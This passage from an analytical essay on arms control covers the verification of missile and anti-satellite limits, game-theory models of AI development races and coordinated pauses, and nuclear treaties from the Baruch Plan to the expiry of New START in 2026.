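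Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the same change to satellite surveillance, which they argue had improved enough for each side to check the limits on its own. Vaynman, who helped write both studies, and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate emphasised differences between the rockets, not better cameras. The two explanations are compatible, since a satellite has to photograph a silo before an analyst can recognise it as military.

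Other things had changed as well. Vaynman and Volpe note in their appendix that in 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles, expected to catch up and did not want limits that would prevent this. American officials also worried that inspections would expose their own warhead designs. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) attributes Cold War arms control partly to the superpowers' shared wish to contain challenges to their dominance of world politics. The rocket case shows that easier monitoring made limits possible without inspections, but it cannot show that monitoring was the main obstacle in 1964. The limits that followed were also shallow, as the SALT figures show.

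### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites had a few specialised uses, and American analysts could usually identify the purpose of Soviet ones. In 1966 they thought it would be extremely hard for the Soviet Union to hide bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without provisions for verification.

During the 1970s satellites spread into navigation, targeting, shipping and surveying, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first talks the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The United States refused, because it regarded the shuttle as civilian, but it struggled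 to find a way to prove this.

The timing strengthens the case, because general hostility between the superpowers cannot explain why they reached agreements on nuclear weapons but not on anti-satellite weapons in the same years. They signed SALT II in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were making little progress. In the late 1980s they agreed to detailed inspections of missiles but still could not agree on satellites.

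Governments may cite verification as an excuse to keep a weapon they want, so their public explanations deserve some suspicion. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal sensitive information. The Carter administration's internal records are better evidence because that administration was seeking a ban. In 1977 its senior officials privately expected verification to be extremely difficult.

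Even so, the case does not separate the effect of difficult verification from the effect of centrality, because satellites became harder to inspect during the same years in which armies and companies came to depend on them. A state that relies on its satellites has more reason to ban the weapons that threaten them, but also more to lose from a ban that restricts its own spacecraft. The American refusal to limit the shuttle suggests that civilian value was part of the obstacle.

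### How far the evidence supports the view

Vaynman and Volpe's integration score measures how widely a technology is used, not how much advantage it gives. They score long-range rockets and nuclear technology as niche, although they recognise that both matter greatly to military power. Conventional explosives score high because armies and mining companies use them widely. The 29 episodes can therefore be used to test whether widespread use prevents agreement, but not whether decisive military value does. Testing the centrality claim would require a separate score for how much a state would lose by giving up the technology.

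Many of the 16 agreements also demanded little. An agreement counts if it limited military uses "to some degree", and a limit on numbers in one border zone is enough. Firearms and machine guns appear among the successes, though no major army has given them up. The same treaty can count more than once, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe does for combat aircraft and armoured vehicles. The centrality claim predicts shallow agreements for valuable technologies, so their existence does not refute it. Easy detection also does not guarantee compliance, since navies openly broke the interwar submarine rules.

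A more basic difficulty is that Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them. They give chemical weapons and post-1953 biotechnology identical scores, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, yet treat chemical weapons as niche and biotechnology as integrated. The chemical agreement has intrusive inspections and the biological one has no verification, so each technology is classified in the way that best fits the theory. If chemical weapons were also placed in the dead zone with biotechnology, their inspection regime would be a clear counterexample.

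Aircraft raise a similar doubt. Vaynman and Volpe score them as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020, while Coe and Vaynman explain the lack of interwar limits by the difficulty of telling bombers from civilian planes. Scoring interwar aircraft as hard to distinguish would help the theory, since it would add a failure to the dead zone. But the disagreement suggests that reasonable people could place the same technology in different cells.

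The predictions of "modest prospects" are also hard to refute. For niche technologies that are hard to distinguish, both a treaty with inspections and the failure of the 1964 missile talks count as strong support. This is fair if the aim is to explain what negotiators argued about, but less useful for predicting whether they will agree.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the technical problem of proving compliance matters, but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. The answer affects which failures count as evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left electricity, semiconductors and other enabling technologies out of their data because these are not weapons in themselves. They score most of the excluded examples as integrated and hard to distinguish, and no international agreements limit them. Including them would have made the results look stronger,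 but Vaynman and Volpe point out that states had little to gain from mutual restraint. States may also have had little to gain from limiting motor vehicles, which Vaynman and Volpe kept in the data and counted as strong support, although they list no attempt to limit them.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies tested either. Vaynman and Volpe write in their conclusion that they expect it to fall into the dead zone, but this is a forecast from their theory.

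## The view that shared danger can outweigh advantage

A technology powerful enough to defeat a rival could also ruin its owner. It may fail in use, or thieves may turn it against the state that built it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions cyberweapons that criminal groups stole from the US government and used, putting Americans at risk along with everyone else.

The centrality claim is about what a state gives up when it accepts a limit, but the limit also binds its rival. The more dangerous the technology is to both states, the more each gains from the other's restraint. A very powerful technology could therefore be easier to limit than a moderately useful one, if the danger grows faster than the advantage as technologies become more powerful.

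### Raising the harm in the two-state example

In the two-state example, with a lead worth a = 10, a benefit to any developer of b = 2 and a harm to both states of h = 3, the threshold for restraint was 0.69. Raising h to 9 lowers the threshold to 0.16, which almost any government would meet. A state that breaks the limit then gains 3 instead of 9, and it loses 16 instead of 4 in each later round of joint development.

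When h is above 12, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because developing changes its payoff by a + b − h, which is now negative. Neither state gains by cheating, so they need no inspections or threats.

This result depends on the harm falling on the developer too. If development harms only the other state, the threshold becomes (a + b)/(a + h), which is 0.63 when h is 9. The harm would have to reach 66 to lower the threshold to 0.16, and no amount of harm would remove the temptation to develop.

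Harm to the developer must also be large relative to the advantage. The United States kept building aircraft during the Second World War even though, as Stafford and colleagues note, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people while the military was moving quickly from biplanes to jets.

The states must also believe in the harm. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, h = 9 represents a 9 percent chance of disaster in each round. For a government whose advisers put the chance at 3 percent, h is 3 and the threshold is again 0.69.

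Disagreement can be worse than moderate concern on both sides. Suppose one state thinks h is 13 and the other thinks it is 3. The more worried state will never develop the technology, even after its rival has, because it believes that doing so would only make things worse. The rival therefore has no retaliation to fear and expects to gain 9 in every round by developing it alone.

### When danger slows a race

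Models of technology races reach different conclusions about danger, largely because the competitors in them have different choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In their model, no team can stay out of the race, and each decides only how many precautions to take.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses:

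s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is above 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. As μ approaches zero, skill matters so little that cutting corners is almost the only way to win, and the teams drop all precautions.

All the teams in this model know about the danger and would suffer from it, yet they may still take a very high risk. The model has only one round, so nobody can punish recklessness later. At full enmity, the teams also consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, so a losing team would be no worse off if a disaster happened.

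Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. When two teams with the same values of μ and e know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The information in the model is about who is ahead. The teams have no agreement to inspect, so the result does not undermine the case for inspections.

Stafford and colleagues model two competing states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. The most powerful version available is the most likely to win the race and also the most likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces it by e, which is always less than 1. The model therefore assumes that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

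In one example, enmity is low (e = 0.3) and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold off. Above 20 percent, the leader can hold off too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy a safer version. These results are best cases because Stafford and colleagues pick the least risky outcome wherever their model allows several.

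Greater danger can therefore make a race safer overall. Conversely, a safety improvement that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to return to full deployment, making a disaster more likely. When enmity is higher, the technology has to be more dangerous before the states show the same caution.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that has fallen behind doesn't deploy early if its rivals are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. If they are very hostile and it has a fair chance, it gambles by deploying early. The leader may then deploy early too, hoping to win before the other side causes a disaster. Shared danger can therefore speed up a race when each state thinks the main danger is its rival's carelessness.

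The first nuclear test shows that people may accept a danger to everyone, including themselves. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry persisted until the test in 1945, and the physicists went ahead anyway. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear of a German one, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

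In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show more precisely how much danger it takes to slow a race. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

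In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing (advancing no faster than safety research). If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is a stable outcome and racing regardless of the rival no longer is. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Both cutoffs rise with α, which means that the more a firm gains from its own progress, the greater the danger must be to slow the race. Part of the centrality claim therefore holds in this model.

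Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or pace, although both would be better off pacing. In one worked example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate. It would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, and this small difference is enough to keep it racing.

Greater danger can also reduce the need for verification. When danger is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if firms can't hide their progress for too long. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long they can hide it. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

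Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would stop in time if they could watch each other. The same can happen if each suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

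All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how pairs of people behaved in a simplified race. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but the player who chose it built up a private risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The experimenters concluded that players chose unsafe development partly because of their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only because of their attitudes to risk. Volunteers are a poor stand-in for governments, but these players bore all the risk of their own unsafe choices, which should have favoured caution.

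### Grace's argument that coordination may be easy

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", according to *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordinating a pause on AI would be so hard. She names four people who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while they compete to build it: Hassabis, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done. If they met and decided that they all wanted to pause, she asks, could they really not win over the others they need and work out how to check compliance?

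Grace recognises that China's leader is one of the people they would need. But she doubts that he can't be swayed by reason or incentives, or that he is determined to build AI however dangerous it is to his own country.

Her argument usefully corrects the habit of treating an arms race as a force that nobody controls. But it consists mostly of questions, and some of them have discouraging answers. Checking compliance is more than a detail to settle after deciding to stop, as the Carter administration found when it sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The executives' public warnings also do not show how much danger they would privately accept for a lead.

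Grace had already argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a catastrophic machine should at least consider not building it, instead of trying to build a safer one first. She disputed that technology follows an inevitable path and pointed out that people have declined to pursue many technologies.

Technologies that people chose not to build are easy to overlook because they leave few traces. They refute the claim that people always build what they can. They are weaker evidence about valuable technologies, since people may have abandoned some of them because they expected little benefit. To support the view that shared danger can outweigh advantage, a case needs evidence that the people who held back expected a large advantage and gave it up because of the risk.

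### The replacement problem

Even if today's leading developers stopped, others might overtake them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. People behind several of these programmes dismissed safety concerns.

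The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead despite the danger. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent for the five people Grace discusses and more than 97 percent for the 72 developers in the survey. But the survey is six years old, and it counted programmes, not organisations able to match the leaders. What matters is how many could replace a leader that stopped, and that number may be much closer to Grace's five.

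Replacement also exposes a weakness in the two-state example, which assumes that each developer adds the same harm. If one developer is enough to cause the disaster, a second benefits from developing without adding to the danger. Suppose a is 10, b is 2 and h is 15. If the other state holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back and −3 by developing, so it holds back. If the other state develops, it gets −25 by holding back and −13 by developing, so it develops. A state that expects its rival to develop will therefore do the same, however large h is.

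Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt as the fish run out and the damage becomes visible. It argues that AGI has no comparable process, because progress does not use up the prize, the first to succeed may stay ahead permanently, and competitors cannot easily see each other's safety failures.

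The post accepts that if racing makes developers likely to lose control of what they build, the prize for winning may not be real, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) goes further and argues that racing is against a state's own interest because it sacrifices safety for speed, its benefits may be overestimated, and it makes opponents more likely to race. This gives a state a reason not to start a race, but the argument is weaker for a state that is sure its rival will race anyway.

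Another response is to offer potential replacements something in return for staying out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. It also covers only the states that join.

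### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the danger view would be two rivals refusing to limit a technology that they agreed seriously threatened them both, even though they could check each other's compliance. Their refusal would be weaker evidence if a third state were ready to develop the technology in their place, although that would show how much the view depends on including every capable developer.

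To avoid circular reasoning, historians need evidence of how much danger governments saw before the talks ended, such as internal risk estimates or spending on protection. Public warnings are weaker evidence, because a government may exaggerate a danger to restrain a rival or play it down to protect its own programme.

Historians also need to compare the danger with the advantage as governments saw them. A state that expects a decisive lead and a 3 percent chance of disaster may refuse a limit on the technology without contradicting the view. The most useful cases are those in which fear rose suddenly, as in some nuclear crises, while the technology's value and the means of inspecting it stayed much the same.

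## Nuclear weapons: how far military advantage blocked control

Nuclear weapons offer a fairly clean test of how far military advantage blocks control, because they can destroy an enemy state but add almost nothing to economic output, so b is close to zero in the two-state example. Two rivals therefore share an interest in a limit whenever the weapons endanger them both, though each may not be able to trust the other to keep it. If military advantage alone blocks control, limits on nuclear weapons should have been shallow or applied mainly to states without them. Many limits fit that description, but not all.

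### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. That March, advisers led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a senior public official, concluded that inspectors alone could not police nuclear plants run by rival governments, because plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They proposed that an international body own the dangerous plants instead. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations, and Baruch added his own terms.

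One explanation for why governments considered such a radical idea is that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made them take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Hatz (2025) reports this explanation in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

Under the plan, a new International Atomic Development Authority would control uranium and thorium from the mine onward. It would own or manage every plant that could produce material for bombs, and would license and inspect safer work such as research. No government could then lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

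The order of the steps caused much of the trouble. States would first sign a treaty and set up the Authority, whose staff would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including in Soviet territory. The United States would release its knowledge and hand over its plants as each stage of control began to work. It would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the whole system was operating, including agreed punishments for violators.

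Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto those punishments. The UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block Council action. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in an organisation full of American allies, so it refused to give up its veto. Acheson thought Baruch's demand was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

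Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and work out controls later.

Each side feared that the other's plan would leave it vulnerable before all the steps were complete. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and shown foreigners its uranium deposits and factories while the United States still had bombs. The United States might then have found a reason never to give them up. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

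Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would lose 10 if it accepted the plan and the Americans stopped halfway, lose 2 if it refused and raced to build its own bomb, and lose nothing if the plan succeeded. It should accept only if it thinks the plan has at least an 80 percent chance of being completed. Negotiators can often reduce this risk by dividing a deal into small steps. That is harder with a nuclear monopoly, because a state with ten bombs has most of the advantage of a state with twenty when its rival has none.

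In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and Soviet leaders' belief that the plan was an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The last explanation fits the argument about relative gains well, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected the plan whatever the order of its steps. The case also doesn't show how much military advantage mattered apart from the problem of verification, because the United States would not disarm without checks and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors while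 the United States kept its advantage.

### What later treaties limited

After 1946, negotiators gave up on international ownership and sought narrower limits.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests and the size of arsenals |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 |
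| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and the warheads themselves |
| START I, 1991 | Deployed long-range warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |
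| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |

States exploited the gaps in these treaties. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it, all underground. SALT I allowed several warheads on each missile, and both superpowers added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

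START I was more demanding than New START in both its checks and its cuts. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that START I let each side make routine visits and also visit suspect sites at short notice. At some plants, inspectors from the other side were present around the clock and could examine any vehicle large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. New START dropped the permanent presence and relied on periodic visits and data exchanges. The paper suggests that this was because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

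The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen by more than four-fifths, to 12,187, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate reported in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. Such a large reduction in the most powerful weapons ever built is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the centrality claim.

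Treaties do not account for all of the reductions in nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany no longer had enemy targets within range. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear losing control of weapons scattered across a country that was breaking up.

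### Low cost, better checking or fear

These successes have three common explanations: the limits cost the parties little advantage, checking had improved, or a crisis had frightened them.

All three seem to fit the 1963 test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war the previous October, and fallout from tests worried the public. Outsiders could detect explosions above ground from far away. Both sides could keep improving their weapons by testing underground.

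The same leaders had also wanted to ban underground tests, but they disagreed about how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Fear of war applied to underground tests too, so it can't explain why the leaders left them out of the ban. Fear of fallout might, because underground tests released much less of it. The leaders may also have left them out because compliance was hard to check, or because a complete ban would have stopped weapons development that both militaries valued.

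The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty helps separate the effect of verification problems from the effect of military advantage. By the time it opened for signature in 1996, scientists had become much better at detecting underground explosions. The US Senate still rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Some senators doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, but others wanted to keep the option of testing. Better detection had therefore weakened resistance to a test ban without ending it.

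SALT I owed more to easier verification and modest terms than to fear. The superpowers could now count each other's launchers without inspections, and the freeze required little of either. The Soviet Union had also caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind, as it would have in 1964.

In the 1980s, fear of nuclear war moved the United States and the Soviet Union towards arms control, but concern for military advantage limited what they could agree. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared jointly in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that declaration with helping to prepare the way for the INF Treaty and START I. But when the two men discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, the talks broke down because each feared the consequences of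 giving way on Reagan's plan for missile defences.

The INF Treaty required each side to give up less than abolition would have. Each could still hit most of the same targets with other missiles, and negotiators had redesigned the inspections to expose fewer secrets. Fear may explain why the leaders negotiated, but not why they agreed to eliminate one class of missile after failing to agree on abolition a year earlier.

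START I fits the view that states accept limits when they give up little military advantage better than the view that fear produces restraint. Each side had more than 10,000 long-range warheads in the late 1980s, so each could give up thousands and still be able to destroy the other. Fear explains the treaty less well because the superpowers made these much deeper cuts as the Cold War was ending and the danger of war seemed to be falling.

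A small loss of military advantage therefore helps explain every success, while fear varies much more from case to case. This supports a modified form of the centrality claim. The amount of advantage a particular limit took away predicted whether the superpowers would accept it, and a state can give up many weapons without losing much of the advantage they provide.

### The unequal bargain

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. His forecast is only a rough guide to what would have happened without a treaty, because he was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries also never wanted the bomb, so they gave up little by joining the NPT.

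For others it was a substantial commitment. The NPT bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The promise has no deadline, and the treaty does not require the five to admit inspectors.

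The superpowers wrote most of this bargain together. In 1968 they agreed to stop other states from getting the bomb, four years before they agreed to limit their own missiles. By 1986 the world had almost twice as many warheads as in 1968. This is strong evidence that powerful states limit others more readily than themselves. Rabitz finds the same pattern beyond nuclear weapons. For example, states with strong cyberwarfare capabilities are less inclined to support international controls than other states.

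Enforcement is unequal too. The IAEA can't punish states itself. Wasil and colleagues explain that its 35-member board guarantees 13 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology and can refer a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The five recognised nuclear states are also the Council's five permanent members. They still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, so each can block action against itself or a friend.

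However, countries without the bomb also had their own reasons to accept the bargain. A country that gives up the bomb gains if its neighbours do the same, and several that could have built one had American protection. Hatz reports the argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That supports the danger view, although the danger they agreed to reduce came from other countries' weapons.

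Compliance with the treaty also looks better than it might have if every state had joined. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons and never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Better inspections made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran possible, but they could not keep the United States in it once its government wanted different terms. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran began a secret weapons programme in the late 1990s, and an opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed its hidden work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and UN sanctions and negotiations led to the deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspections. The United States left in 2018 although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. American officials objected partly to what the deal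 did not cover, such as ballistic missiles. Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew.

### Civilian nuclear power

Japan and South Korea rely heavily on nuclear power, yet both accept IAEA inspectors, who count nuclear material and check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. This counts against the idea that economic use makes control harder, because civilian nuclear power should then have been harder to inspect in countries that depend on it.

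Safety rules for the same reactors are much weaker. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states had binding agreements on who would pay for accidents but relied mainly on voluntary standards to prevent them. Within a year, they adopted two conventions that require states to report accidents quickly and help one another afterwards, but do nothing to prevent accidents. Rabitz cites these conventions as evidence of how little changed.

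The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It made existing technical guidance legally binding but not much stricter. Its rules on closing unsafe reactors are vague, and its provisions for reporting, review and compliance are weak. Rabitz cites one legal scholar who traces these weaknesses directly to the nuclear industry's preferences.

Comparing the two kinds of inspection is useful because both apply to the same technology. An inspector who counts fuel barely affects how much electricity a reactor produces, but one who could order a reactor to close would threaten the power supply. Ukraine kept Chernobyl's last working reactor running until December 2000 because it needed the electricity. Economic dependence thus seems to have blocked safety limits that threatened the power supply, but not safeguards, which barely affected it. The great powers also had more reason to support safeguards,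 which kept other countries from getting the bomb, than strict safety rules, which would have restricted their own reactors.

Even a limit that requires a large sacrifice can succeed if a state gets something valuable in return. Lithuania closed two Chernobyl-type reactors, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union, although they had produced most of its electricity. Rabitz uses the term "linkage" for such trades across separate issues. This case contradicts the strongest version of the centrality claim, but a small country seeking to join a rich union is a poor model for a great power.

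### Why early rules are weak and late rules change little

Rabitz uses nuclear power to illustrate a general theory that starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments could still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive.

Rabitz argues that this is worse between states. A few countries usually own most of a new technology. They receive its benefits and want freedom to use it, while other countries worry more about harms that cross their borders. Nobody is sure what the technology will do or whether it will work at scale or be profitable, so governments also disagree about what they would gain from a rule. The result is a collective action problem. States would do better together but cannot agree to act, so they settle for voluntary guidelines.

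Both obstacles then shrank. Nuclear power had spread to 32 countries by 2024, and engineers had learned that permanent waste storage was difficult, that reactors struggled to compete on cost and that no design could eliminate accidents. This knowledge should in principle have made stronger rules possible, but by then reactors were locked in through their ties to armed forces, funding agencies, universities and energy policy. The early voluntary rules added to this lock-in because governments based their binding rules on them. Intervention therefore fails at first because states can't agree, and later because they no longer want to change much.

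The theory explains the safety rules reasonably well, and the Baruch Plan fits its first half, since distribution was as unequal as possible in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But the biggest arms cuts came more than forty years after the first bomb, when the weapons were embedded in the American and Soviet militaries. According to the theory, lock-in should have prevented cuts as deep as those in START I. Rabitz's cases are civilian, so the cuts do not refute his account of nuclear power, but they suggest that a large political change can weaken lock-in.

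His evidence for lock-in is also indirect. He argues that states would have adopted better safety rules without it, but nobody can observe what they would have done. Even if the technology had been new, governments might have refused international oversight of reactors because it was costly or because they guarded their sovereignty.

Lock-in overlaps with centrality, since a society usually depends on a technology it has built itself around. But the centrality claim implies that states should find it fairly easy to limit a new technology they don't yet depend on, while Rabitz expects them to fail then too, for other reasons.

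### After New START

New START ended on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than fifty years no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and said a new treaty should include China.

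The treaty's checks had stopped working long before it expired. Both sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia formally barred them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Putin argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites in such circumstances. His objection resembles the trade-off between transparency and security, although he may also have wanted to pressure Washington. The obstacle was not technical, since the two countries had known how to carry out inspections for decades.

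The current obstacle is disagreement over which countries a treaty should include. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Russia replied that if China joined, Britain and France should too. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

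The NPT is stronger legally than politically. Its members met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards.

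The draft had already lost much of its content. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START, along with expressions of concern about North Korea. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. These failures are weak evidence that the NPT's limits have collapsed, because the conferences work by consensus and the treaty remains in force whether or not they produce a document. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, described in Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, is a more serious sign.

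On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement about nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A treaty followed the original statement in 1987, but repeating it has so far led to nothing comparable, so such statements are a weak predictor of restraint.

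More warheads are now ready for use. SIPRI's count of warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces rose from 3,912 to 4,012 during 2025, although the total stock fell slightly. Space War's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reports that SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon too, because states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster.

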